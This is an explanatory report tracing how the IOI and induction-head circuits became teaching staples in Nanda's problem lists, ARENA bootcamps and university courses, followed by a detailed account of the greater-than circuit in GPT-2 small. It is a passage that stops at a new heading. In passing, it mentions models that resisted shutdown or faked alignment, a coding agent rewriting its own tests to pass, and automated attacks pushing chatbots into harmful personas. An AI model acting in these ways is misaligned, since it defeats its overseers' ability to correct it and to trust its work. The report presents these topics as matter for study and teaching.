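Nanda suggested looking through Neuroscope, his website showing which texts most activate each neuron, for a task like IOI, with a predictable structure and ideally a solution that someone could write as code. The reader could then apply the steps in the IOI notebook. He also pointed out that with a one-layer model, the reader could work directly from the weights. This is only one exchange, but in it Nanda used IOI both as the example of a good problem and as the source of a method for solving it.

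### What the 200 problems were

Nanda said the IOI paper heavily inspired his post on circuits in the wild, where he called for at least 20 published circuits. He graded each problem by difficulty, from A (easiest) to D.

Jay Bailey, who had been reading the series, wanted to see all the problems in one place and made a public table, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has one column for finished work and another for people to list what they are working on. It divides the 38 problems about circuits in the wild into five groups.

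| Group | Problems | Of these, about induction heads | Problems with finished work listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Computer code | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions of the IOI paper | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Confusing things about models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Larger models | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 5 | 6 |

Sixteen of the 38 problems (42%) extend the IOI paper or concern induction heads. This strict count excludes two problems on related behaviour, one about continuing numbered lists and the other about translating between languages.

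The IOI problems include three graded A, four graded B and four graded C. An easier one is to find out whether the circuit's early heads also have backups, and a harder one is to work out what the MLP layers contribute. The induction problems include three graded B, one graded between B and C, and one graded C. One of them is to check whether GPT-2 small contains induction heads of the pointer-arithmetic kind that Anthropic's readers had built by hand.

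IOI stands out most among the easiest problems. In *Circuits in the wild*, a later version of the table sorted by difficulty, only five problems are graded A. In two of them, readers find a behaviour of their own to study, and the other three extend IOI. Nanda's starter guide advised beginners to choose a problem graded A or B, so anyone who wanted the easiest ready-made problem about circuits in real models would end up with IOI. One of the three IOI problems is to check whether the same circuit arises in versions of GPT-2 small trained from five different random starting points. According to a note, Redwood's code should work for it almost unchanged.

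The full list was much broader. A later table of the whole series, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows, some of them variants of the same problem. Of the 301 rows outside the circuits category, 36 (12%) mention IOI or induction. IOI appears in 17 and induction in 20, with one row counted in both. Many of the others are about single neurons, image models or agents that play games.

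Several of the 36 rows are problems that use the circuits to test a method. One is to find cases where ablation gives misleading results, with IOI's backup heads as a suggested starting point. Another is to develop a better way to find the texts that most activate an attention head, with the recommendation to check it on induction circuits and then on IOI. These problems gave people reasons to learn the two circuits even if they wanted to work on something else.

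### Which problems people took up

The table has entries as late as May 2025, but it lists finished work for only six of the 38 problems about circuits in the wild. Four of the six are unrelated to IOI or induction heads and cover continuing familiar sequences such as the days of the week, recalling facts, choosing pronouns, and adding numbers. The other two are the A-graded IOI problems about retrained copies of GPT-2 small and about backups for the early heads. For both, the table links to a shared Google document, not a paper. In January 2025, a volunteer signed up for the third A-graded IOI problem, which asks how duplicate token heads avoid matching the current token with itself.

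No finished work is listed for any of the eight harder IOI problems or the five induction problems. In 2023, volunteers signed up for one problem from each group, and the volunteer who chose the induction problem noted that they weren't investigating it very deeply.

At least five of the seven beginner problems about small models trained on artificial tasks, such as sorting a list or finding the larger of two numbers, also have some work listed. Four harder problems in the same category concern IOI or induction heads, and none of them has any work listed.

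This suggests that ease mattered more than topic. The list made IOI the easiest place to start on circuits in real models, and a few people started there. But there is no sign that people rushed to work on the two circuits, or that those who started with an easy IOI problem went on to the harder ones.

The table is incomplete because it relies on people reporting their own work. Its entry for three-letter acronyms shows only that someone signed up in July 2023, although researchers later published a circuit for that task. The table also leaves out people who worked through an IOI notebook without taking on an open problem, who may well have been the larger group.

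In a talk called *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda told an audience with mixed knowledge of the field that the talk was partly an advertisement for his list. About a year and a half after the list came out, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published its own project ideas. Its researchers called lists like Nanda's very useful to people entering the field, but said that many of his ideas no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier.

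### Weekend hackathons

Hackathons gave beginners a deadline and an audience. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran one in late 2022, at which about 70 people submitted 25 projects. Nanda gave the opening talk on interpretability with EasyTransformer and helped judge the entries.

One of the four winning projects began with a puzzle from the IOI paper, the backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. Lucas Jun Koba Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil tested whether the effect depends on how the experimenter removes the name movers. They found that similar backups took over whichever replacement they used for the missing output, and they also found what they called "backup backup heads". Nanda found these the most exciting part and wanted to know why they respond as they do.

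Because the circuit was well documented, the project's team already knew which heads to remove and roughly what should happen, so it could spend its one weekend on a new question. But the other three winning projects studied neither circuit. They looked at what makes single neurons activate, the side effects of editing a model's factual knowledge, and a network that plays Connect Four.

Nanda wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for Apart's next interpretability hackathon, in early 2023, cutting his advice down to what someone could use in a weekend. He told participants to watch his video on transformers, skim the TransformerLens demo, copy it into a free online notebook and pick one of the open problems. He advised them not to spend time setting up software. One team produced a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns, which Bailey's table lists as the finished work on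 that problem.

### How the reading advice changed

Nanda's first reading list, from October 2022, sorted papers into four levels of priority. He put the first induction-head paper at the top level. He wanted readers to learn how the circuit works and why a one-layer model can't contain it, but said they could skip the eigenvalues. He put the second induction-head paper one level down and advised readers to skim most of the supporting evidence because the paper went "way overboard on rigour". He found it striking that induction heads form at about the same time in all models, but thought this result was somewhat overblown, since his own preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depends on training settings.

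The IOI paper was at the third level. Nanda described it as the most detailed account of a circuit he knew of, and thought it gave a good sense of how researchers can fool themselves and correct their mistakes. He said the circuit had 28 heads, the number in the workshop version, so he was recommending IOI to newcomers before the 26-head version became standard.

His starter guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, opened the series of open problems in December 2022 and put more weight on practice. He told newcomers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. Induction heads came first, as part of the basics, in a TransformerLens tutorial by Callum McDougall. He told them to work through the tutorial until they understood 80% of the solutions.

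After the basics, newcomers could study one paper closely, try an open problem, or read more widely. Nanda suggested borrowing code from the IOI notebook for studying a paper or trying a problem. For wider reading, he recommended his videos on the two induction-head papers and the IOI paper. Whichever option they chose, newcomers were likely to learn about induction heads first and IOI soon afterwards.

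By mid-2024, Nanda no longer gave the two circuits equal prominence. His *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024) still calls the first induction-head paper an "absolute classic" and says readers should learn how an induction head works. But it puts the second induction-head paper in a bonus section, for work he considered worth knowing about but not essential. He thought that nothing important in the field had properly built on that paper, and that its most important idea, the induction head, had come from the earlier one.

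Nanda still called IOI "the classic paper" on finding a circuit for a narrow task, and said he had gained a lot from replicating the circuit and thinking about it. He was less sure that newcomers should spend much effort on the paper itself, and preferred that they learn to do IOI from a coding tutorial. He now recommended later papers for learning about negative and backup heads, and wasn't sure he would still ablate connections with averages, as the paper did, rather than patch between pairs of prompts.

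He was more sceptical about research that imitated the paper, though less than two years earlier he had been asking newcomers for more circuits like IOI. He wrote that work on narrow circuits had been very popular in 2023 but had since gone somewhat out of fashion. He saw little value in more manual studies on small models. He still wanted researchers to automate the work, apply it to larger models and more important tasks, or combine it with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features.

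Another year and a half later, Nanda said that this second list had probably taken him five to ten hours and that he had sent many people to it. He thought experienced researchers could make such material fairly easily but usually didn't because they were busy. He also said that such lists go out of date quickly and that his own badly needed an update, but that even about a year of use justified the effort.

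Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, recommends spending at most a month on the basics. It organises them by technique and lists activation patching, linear probes and sparse autoencoders among the essentials. Learners should understand each technique well enough to code it on a simple model such as GPT-2 small. For practice, the guide recommends exercises from the ARENA bootcamp, which teaches both circuits. Nanda also suggests giving the first induction-head paper to a language model and asking for exercises that test one's understanding of transformers.

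The guide warns that newcomers often work on older topics that its author no longer considers productive, because they are catching up on the literature and don't realise that the field has moved on. By then he thought that the hope of reverse-engineering a whole model into something people can understand was "basically doomed". In his view, models have some understandable high-level structure and a very long tail of small heuristics that matter less and less.

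He made an exception for first projects, suggesting that learners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about whether the topic is new or fashionable. A newcomer can therefore practise on IOI and still follow his advice, even though he had stopped recommending studies like it as research.

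## How bootcamps and university courses took them up

The ARENA exercises that Nanda's 2025 guide recommends go back to a bootcamp that Redwood ran twice in 2022. Redwood was studying IOI that same year, so some of the bootcamp's participants heard about the circuit before the paper came out.

### From Redwood's bootcamps to ARENA

Redwood Research designed MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, to teach people interested in AI alignment the machine learning skills it requires. The first round took place in January 2022, about a month after Anthropic's first induction-head paper. The second, in August, included a talk on indirect object identification (IOI). Callum McDougall, who later wrote much of ARENA's material, got his basic understanding of the circuit from that talk. In early 2023 he explained IOI to participants at an MLAB spin-off in Boston.

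Redwood Research did not plan a third MLAB. In the winter of 2022–23 it ran REMIX, a month-long programme in which a larger group did interpretability research in parallel. Redwood modelled the projects on three of its own studies, on induction heads, IOI and a small model trained to judge whether brackets balance. It had few other examples to offer because, by its own account, researchers had explained almost no interesting behaviours of machine learning models, even very small ones.

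With so many people working at once, Redwood needed a way to check their explanations, so it used causal scrubbing. This algorithm swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a proposed explanation is right. If the model's performance drops, something in the explanation is wrong. The algorithm can reject an explanation but can't confirm one. Redwood also pointed applicants to IOI's backup heads as an example of why careful experiments matter.

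O'Rourke and McDougall describe ARENA's second round, which ran for six weeks in May and June 2023. They drew the curriculum from MLAB, from a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and from feedback on the first round. Most of the opening chapter on neural networks came from MLAB's exercises, and much of the interpretability material came from Nanda's open-source work. The chapter on transformers and interpretability took eight days, longer than any other taught chapter.

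Participants liked that chapter best. They gave it a median rating of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and how well the material was structured. For structure, the chapter on reinforcement learning got 6 and the one on training large models got 5. The organisers thought these later chapters scored lower largely because fewer people had tested them. If so, the ratings partly reflect how much work had already gone into the interpretability exercises, and are weak evidence that the subject is better suited to beginners.

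O'Rourke and McDougall also thought interpretability took up too much of the course. They saw good reasons to teach it, since experiments give quick feedback and newcomers can do research without much computing power or prior knowledge. But they believed it was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much material about it. This was their impression as organisers, with no comparison group to test it against. They planned to add other subjects, including adversarial training and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

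ARENA's in-person rounds have been small. Intake tripled from the third round to the fourth and has been lower since.

| Round | Dates | Participants | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 3.0 | early 2024 | 11 | not reported |
| ARENA 4.0 | September–October 2024 | 33 | about 350 |
| ARENA 5.0 | 2025 | 28 | about 330 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | about 280 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | about 370 |
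| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 571 |

The six rounds had 154 participants in total, and the free online exercises reach many more people. After the second round, O'Rourke and McDougall counted more than 2,800 unique visitors to the exercise site and over 300 members in the Slack group. Another bootcamp, ML4Good, had asked to use parts of the material. Nanda's trainees at MATS, a research mentoring programme, used the material extensively, and six of the 15 rated it among their three most helpful resources.

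### Turning a notebook into exercises

McDougall has described his three-step process for writing a set of exercises, using the sets on IOI, superposition and function vectors as his main examples. Superposition is a model's way of storing more features than it has dimensions, and a function vector is an activation that makes a model carry out a task such as naming antonyms.

1. Find existing code, ideally a self-contained notebook.
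2. Replicate the main results in a new notebook. Wherever something is unclear, work it out and write down the explanation. Put the code into short functions with many comments.
3. Go back through the notebook as a student would, and turn it into exercises that each test one idea.

In the last step, McDougall draws on his experience of the replication. He teaches students the theory he needed to know, and often writes hints for the places where he got stuck.

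McDougall started the IOI exercises from Nanda's Exploratory Analysis Demo and developed the rest by replicating the IOI paper. Most of the coding went into path patching, which has many variations, some quite complicated. He therefore made the simplest kind the first exercise. Students patch the path from one component directly to the final value of the residual stream, so they don't yet have to handle a second component's inputs. He wanted the exercises to show what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like and to introduce the main ideas of circuit research. The grammar of indirect objects hardly matters for either purpose, so a different task with equally good code could have worked.

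The other two sets show how much work existing code saves. For superposition, Anthropic had published a notebook, and McDougall's early exercises were its code with a few lines removed for students to fill in. For function vectors, he had a demonstration of the software library but no notebook for the paper itself, so he worked mostly from the text. He was also collaborating with some of the paper's authors and could ask them questions.

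McDougall did most of each replication in one intense weekend. If a topic has no working code, the writer may spend that weekend finding out whether the result can be reproduced at all. When two papers are equally instructive, this is a good reason to pick the one with a notebook. Other courses can then borrow tested code from the finished exercises, which makes the topic even easier to teach. IOI had this advantage early, thanks to Redwood's code and Nanda's notebook.

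McDougall's other criteria, such as modest computing needs and a mix of theory and coding, also leave room for judgement. He wants each set to belong to an active area of research, but he exempts material that only lays groundwork. Nanda wrote in 2024 that work on narrow circuits had gone somewhat out of fashion, yet IOI stayed in the course. McDougall hasn't explained why. It may now count as groundwork, or keeping a working set may be easier than replacing it.

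McDougall left out causal tracing, for example, which he considered influential but no longer a very active area of research. He also expected students to find it unsatisfying, because it contains few distinct ideas and consists mainly of carefully executing an exact algorithm. Students would have needed a model to try it on, and the obvious choice was Redwood's bracket classifier. But Redwood's published work on that model was very long and depended on details that don't carry over to other models.

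Causal tracing usually means locating where a model recalls a fact, which has no particular connection to brackets. These details fit causal scrubbing much better, so McDougall may have written the wrong name. If he did, ARENA had dedicated exercises on all three topics that REMIX held up as examples, but never on the method REMIX relied on to check explanations.

### Induction heads were required and IOI was optional

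ARENA has never given the two circuits quite the same status. In its second round, four of the eight days on transformers and interpretability were compulsory. During those days, participants built and trained a transformer, learned to use TransformerLens and located induction heads in a two-layer model. For the other four days, they could choose from the remaining exercise sets or do something else. The optional sets included IOI, superposition, a model that does modular arithmetic and one that classifies strings of brackets.

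BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, lists a later version of the material in its unit *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* and divides it the same way. The two main resources are the sets on building transformers and on TransformerLens and induction heads. IOI is one of six optional sets. The others cover modular arithmetic, brackets, superposition and sparse autoencoders, function vectors, and a model trained on the board game Othello.

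This order makes sense for teaching because an exercise on induction heads can follow directly from building a transformer, and students need it before IOI, whose circuit contains induction heads. IOI is optional, and students who skip it can still do the other optional sets. So every participant in the second round was meant to study induction heads, but an unknown number studied IOI.

Participants' final projects from that round suggest that neither circuit dominated their own research. O'Rourke and McDougall singled out four as particularly impressive, and none was specifically about induction heads or IOI. One looked for the source of misdirected goals in a maze-solving network, another looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to truth, and a third automated attacks that make chatbots adopt harmful personas. The fourth, mentored by Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote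 the IOI paper, studied how information moves through long prompts. The organisers picked these four as favourites, so they might not be typical.

From the fourth round on, ARENA spent a single week on transformers and interpretability. Its reports list both circuits among that week's topics but don't record how many participants completed each set. People who had worked on the original research sometimes came in person. At the seventh round, Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the IOI paper, and Nanda, who had co-written both induction-head papers, gave talks.

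### The 2026 revision

On 27 February 2026, Callum McDougall announced eight new exercise sets, each with one or two days of work. Three of them joined the interpretability chapter:

- Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Students replicate work on true and false statements and on detecting deception.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Students follow a demonstration notebook closely and also build the function that runs the oracle.
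- Attribution graphs map how features influence one another on a single prompt. Students write the code for a graph from scratch before they use a ready-made library.

The other five sets form a new chapter, Alignment Science, about behaviour that people worry about in current models. In one, students study models that misbehave broadly after narrow training on bad examples. In another, they examine cases where a model resisted shutdown or pretended to share its developers' aims, and test whether there is a more ordinary explanation, such as the model being confused. The remaining three cover models' written reasoning, their personas, and AI agents that investigate other AI systems.

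After the revision, the interpretability chapter begins with building a transformer, followed by the introduction to mechanistic interpretability, where students meet induction heads. The next section covers probing and representations, starting with linear probes and including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, and the circuits section follows it. The only dependencies McDougall lists for the eight new sets are the transformer exercises, which he recommends as a prerequisite for all of them, and the introduction, which he calls very useful groundwork for some.

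IOI is therefore not a prerequisite for any of the new material, including the set on attribution graphs. A student can go straight from induction heads to mapping features in a model. IOI remains in the curriculum, probably as set 1.4.1, the first in the circuits section. *Finding circuits in language models*, a study guide from outside ARENA, pairs its week on IOI with ARENA's sets 1.4.1 and 1.4.2, and 1.4.2 is the set on attribution graphs.

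ARENA's eighth round, in May and June 2026, was the first to use the expanded material. ARENA listed eleven topics for the interpretability week, up from nine in the previous round, and both circuits were still among them. Several participants found the pace too intense, and some reported that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. The list is therefore a poor guide to what people studied. They were most likely to reach the early, required sets, so more of them probably studied induction heads than IOI.

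One participant asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities had changed. Interpretability was still the most popular part of the course, with nine of the 26 participants naming it as their favourite, but eight chose reinforcement learning. In the previous round, 15 of 29 had chosen interpretability and five had chosen reinforcement learning. Participants in the eighth round most often asked for more on working with coding agents, attacking models to find their weaknesses, supervising more capable systems, and controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy.

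ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without an AI coding assistant, because some details, such as the matrix multiplications inside attention, are worth working out by hand. McDougall now leans towards having more people use language models to work faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues that a tested course is still more reliable than working from a paper with a coding agent, because the agent can write a decent first version but may later change its own tests to make them pass.

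Ready-made code still helps newer topics enter the course, as it helped IOI in 2023. McDougall built the exercises on activation oracles, for example, around a notebook that came with the research. If agents make papers easier to replicate, an existing notebook should give a topic less of an advantage than it gave IOI.

### University courses in 2025–26

At universities, students usually learn interpretability from a schedule of papers, and neither circuit has such a settled place. The table covers three term-long courses and one lecture. Northeastern University (2026) offered a course run by the Bau Lab, which studies the insides of neural networks. Northeastern's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) is a separate seminar about making interpretability useful in practice. Geva and Gottesman's *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) is a graduate course at Tel Aviv University. Minneker's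 *Interpretability* (2026) is a single lecture in a University of Washington course on language models.

| Course | Induction heads | IOI | What stands beside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern, Bau Lab course, spring 2026 | no reading on the schedule | main reading in week 8 | steering, causal tracing, probes, automated circuit discovery |
| Northeastern, *Actionable Interpretability*, spring 2026 | main reading at the fifth meeting | absent from the reading list | probes, sparse autoencoders, written reasoning, studies of human users |
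| Tel Aviv, October 2025 to January 2026 | 2022 paper optional in week 4; a later paper is a main reading in week 12 | main reading in week 9 | probes, MLP layers, sparse autoencoders, factual recall |
| Washington, one lecture, February 2026 | explained as an example | explained as an example | probes, sparse autoencoders, steering; greater-than circuit named in passing |

All four include at least one of the two circuits, so students who take a course on the subject are likely to come across them. But none of the three full courses starts with either. The Tel Aviv course covers probing and then several ways of translating activations into words before it gets to attention heads. The Northeastern seminar also starts with probing, and the Bau Lab course covers other methods for seven weeks before IOI. Only Tel Aviv assigns a main reading on each circuit, and its main reading on induction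 heads is a later study of how they form during training.

"Default curriculum" therefore describes the bootcamps much better than these courses, and even in the bootcamps it describes induction heads better than IOI. Four courses, two of them from the same university, are too few to establish what is usual across universities, but they show that an instructor can build a full interpretability course without assigning a paper on one or the other of the circuits.

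IOI is more firmly established within the narrower topic of circuit discovery. The Bau Lab and Tel Aviv courses both assign the IOI paper for that topic and list the same two companion papers. One presents ACDC, a method that finds circuits automatically by removing connections that have little effect. The other, by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, covers faster ways to find circuits and whether the results are faithful to the model. Students in both courses therefore read about the limits of the manual approach in the same week as its best-known example.

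The Northeastern seminar is an exception. For its session on circuits, students read one paper that tests whether published circuits meet formal criteria and another that follows circuits through training and across model sizes. They could still encounter IOI, because such research often uses it as a test case.

The aims of the courses explain some of these differences. In the Bau Lab course, each team includes a doctoral student from another field and tries to write a publishable paper on how language models represent a concept from that field. Such a team first needs to find where the concept appears in the model and may never need a complete circuit. Instructors also teach research they know well. The Bau Lab's schedule includes guest lectures by Nikhil Prakash and Sheridan Feucht, and Northeastern University's *Circuits*, the notes for week 8, covers their work alongside IOI as two further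 case studies. Prakash's work is on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which person, and Feucht's is on a form of induction that copies meanings instead of exact tokens.

Students in that course read about the IOI circuit but practise on puns, spending an hour looking for a circuit that handles them. They pool what they have learned about puns in earlier weeks and guess which layers matter. Next they run an automated method that scores every attention head, take the top five heads as a candidate circuit, and patch and ablate those heads to see how much of the effect they account for. The class then discusses whether puns have a clean, small circuit or depend on many components, which nobody knows in advance, and uses IOI as the more localised example for comparison.

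Undated course notes from the Bau Lab give the two circuits more prominence. They devote a chapter to induction heads, and the lab's *Circuit Discovery* treats indirect object identification (IOI) as the first of three examples and only lists several other circuits by name.

Both sets of 2026 teaching notes contain mistakes about the circuits. Northeastern's notes give the name movers as an example of earlier heads changing a later head's keys, but Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. The notes also use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and suggest that induction could produce "John" as the token that followed the first "Mary", but that token is "and".

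Minneker's slides have the previous-token head acting at the second A in the sequence A B … A, but it has to act at B, the position that needs the label "preceded by A". The slides also call IOI a three-layer circuit, although its 26 heads are spread over 11 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. These are small errors in otherwise sound material. A student who codes an induction head would notice the first error because the head fails if the label is in the wrong place, but someone who only reads the slides has no such check.

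Some newer introductions to AI safety leave both circuits out of their learning goals for interpretability. MAIA, an MIT group that runs an AI safety fellowship, wants its fellows to be able to describe what researchers can discover with attribution graphs, linear probes and natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. Fellows should also be able to name at least one concrete finding about a frontier model, so a circuit in GPT-2 small would not count.

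## The greater-than, docstring and gendered-pronoun circuits

In the first half of 2023, researchers described circuits for three more tasks, and all three projects began in programmes or events for newcomers. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu studied how GPT-2 small compares years, working under Alexandre Variengien of the IOI team during Redwood's REMIX programme. Heimersheim and Janiak worked on Python docstrings at MATS, where Neel Nanda mentored them. Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer looked for a gendered-pronoun circuit during a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research.

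### A task with many right answers

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with incomplete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Across prompts, they used 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century.

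GPT-2's tokenizer limited which start years the researchers could use. It splits most years in this range into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but "1700" is a single token. In ordinary text, the token "17" is therefore never followed by "00", so the model doesn't learn to predict it. The researchers excluded start years that are single tokens. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year in each century, so that every sentence had at least one right and one wrong answer that the model could naturally produce.

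IOI's logit difference doesn't suit this task, because a sentence that starts in 1732 has 67 right answers (33 to 99) and 33 wrong ones (00 to 32), not one of each. Hanna and colleagues used two measures instead. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and *p*ᵧ is the probability of the two-digit answer *y*, then

probability difference = (sum of *p*ᵧ for all *y* > YY) − (sum of *p*ᵧ for all *y* ≤ YY)

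cutoff sharpness = *p* at YY + 1, minus *p* at YY − 1

Probability difference and cutoff sharpness both range from −1 to 1. Cutoff sharpness guards against a trivial solution. A model that always answered "99" would have a perfect probability difference without comparing anything, but its cutoff sharpness would almost always be zero.

Across 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its probabilities jumped just after the start year, stayed high for 15 to 20 years and then fell. The researchers suggested that the fall reflects how long wars and dynasties usually last in the training text.

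### A worked example

Hanna and colleagues' conference poster uses the example of a war that began in 1741. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 5% to each of the 20 years after the start year and 0% to every other answer. (These numbers are invented for simplicity, and GPT-2's real probabilities are less regular.) For 1741, the model spreads its probability over 42 to 61, so the probability difference is 20 × 0.05 − 0 = 1 and the cutoff sharpness is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05.

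To find which components carry the start year, the researchers patch in activations from the same sentence with 1701 in place of 1741. If the simplified model used only the patched year, it would spread its probability over 02 to 21. Those answers are right for 1701 but wrong for 1741, so the probability difference would be −1. The table adds other cases, all scored against 1741.

| How the model spreads its probability | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
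|---|---|---|
| evenly over 42–61 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| half over 42–61, half over 02–21 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| evenly over 02–21 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| evenly over all 100 numbers | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| entirely on 99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-2's cutoff sharpness of 6.0% is a gap between the probabilities of two particular years, and it can't be much larger when the model spreads its probability over about 20 years. A negative probability difference after patching means that the model still favours certain years, but the wrong ones.

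The fourth row shows why a single sentence isn't enough. A model that treats all 100 numbers alike scores (98 − 2 × YY) / 100, which is 0.94 for a start year ending in 02 and −0.98 for one ending in 98. These scores nearly cancel out over the whole range of start years. In IOI, by contrast, a model with no preference between the two names has a logit difference of zero on every sentence.

The patched prompt for IOI swaps the repeated name, which makes the original answer wrong, but changing 1741 to 1701 in the greater-than prompt keeps all 58 right answers and adds 40 more (02 to 41). The drop in the greater-than score therefore depends on how the model's probability is spread across the new range, as well as on whether the patched component matters.

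### From the start year to the later years

Like Wang and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They made the comparison sentences by replacing the last two digits of every start year with 01. They tested all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. The largest direct contributions came from MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9).

An MLP layer can't read earlier positions, so another component had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. The researchers patched the inputs to the four MLP layers and found that head 9.1 feeds MLP 9, while heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 feed MLP 8. That makes seven heads, although the paper's figures also label heads 7.11 and 8.10 as part of the circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) count eight in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

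For "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the circuit works roughly as follows.

1. At the final "17", the heads attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream.
2. MLP 8 processes this information, mainly for the use of later MLP layers.
3. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the logits of years after 32.

The researchers multiplied each component's output by the model's output table, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens' scores the component would raise if its output went straight to the logits. For the heads, the token with the largest increase was the start year itself. The name movers in IOI copy the answer, but these heads copy a wrong answer, which the MLP layers have to turn into a preference for larger numbers.

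The roles of the four MLP layers vary. The researchers patched each layer's direct path to the logits and, separately, its paths through later MLP layers.

| MLP layer | Pattern in the logit lens | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | follows the start year, with no split between earlier and later years | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | raises years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
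| 10 | raises years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | not reported | no later MLP exists |

To test the whole circuit, the researchers fed the normal sentence only through its connections and the 01 version through everything else. The test is demanding because most of the model then receives input that favours wrong answers. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's 81.7%, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than before, at 8%. When they instead gave the 01 version to the circuit and the normal sentence to everything else, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. As in the worked example, the negative score suggests that the model now favoured years soon after 01.

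In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested a fuller version of the circuit that traces the computation back to the early layers. On 100 of the original sentences, the probability difference was 72% for the circuit and 84% for GPT-2 small, so the circuit kept about 86% of the model's performance, close to the original figure. They also introduced ACDC, the automatic search method that two of the university courses teach. On this task, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, and Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand.

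### What happens inside the MLP layers

Hanna and colleagues worked in finer detail than the IOI paper by examining individual neurons. They patched the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits and found that most neurons made almost no difference.

None of the important neurons computes greater-than alone, and the architecture explains why. A neuron writes a fixed pattern into the residual stream, and the input changes only how strongly it writes it. Ignoring the final rescaling step, the neurons' combined effect on the score of an answer *y* is

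score(*y*) = *a*₁(YY) · *w*₁(*y*) + *a*₂(YY) · *w*₂(*y*) + …

where *a* is a neuron's activation for a given start year and *w* is its fixed pattern over possible answers. If only one neuron is active, changing the start year makes its pattern stronger or weaker (or flips it) but can't move the boundary between low and high scores from 32 to 41. A sum of several patterns can. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 together produced a rough version of greater-than, and adding more made it sharper.

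This doesn't explain how the right neurons become active for each start year. The researchers found a promising lead when they took 97 sentences, one for each start year, and reduced the activations entering the MLP layers to two dimensions. The points lay clockwise in order of start year. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, showed the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which isn't, did not. Much of this structure was already present in the model's input table, although the years 02 to 09 formed a separate cluster there.

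This ordering is real, but the experiments gave little support for the idea that the MLP layers use it to compare years, and the model may be relying on something else. Removing the two dimensions barely changed performance. Erasing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output reduced the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

### Where the greater-than circuit applies

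The team next tried prompts that keep the two-digit answer but change the wording. GPT-2 small had a probability difference of at least 69% on all three of the following:

- "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17"
- a sentence in which the price of a luxury good ranges from "$ 17YY to $ 17"
- "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17"

The original circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on the first task and 88.9% on the second. It recovered only 67.8% on the number sequence, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. A model can therefore use overlapping but not identical circuits for tasks that look alike to a person.

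GPT-2 small also used the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it favoured later years, even though a war can't start after it ends. It made the same mistake with dates BC, where the numbers should go down. On some other prompts, the model didn't use the circuit when the circuit would have helped. For example, it completed "17YY is smaller than 17" by repeating YY, using a different set of heads and MLP layers.

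These errors bear on whether the model has learned arithmetic or memorised answers. The circuit could be a lookup table, with the heads delivering a start year and the MLP layers retrieving the larger years stored for it. The failure on "smaller than" and the lack of causal evidence for the ordered representation both fit that account. But the model applies the same mechanism to wars, prices and lists of numbers, so it has done more than memorise particular sentences. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

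They cautioned that they had studied a small model and a simple task, and wanted the results checked in larger ones. Some general evidence suggests that such findings can carry over. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that did a job could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and tended to recur in models of other sizes.

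### A chain of heads for Python docstrings

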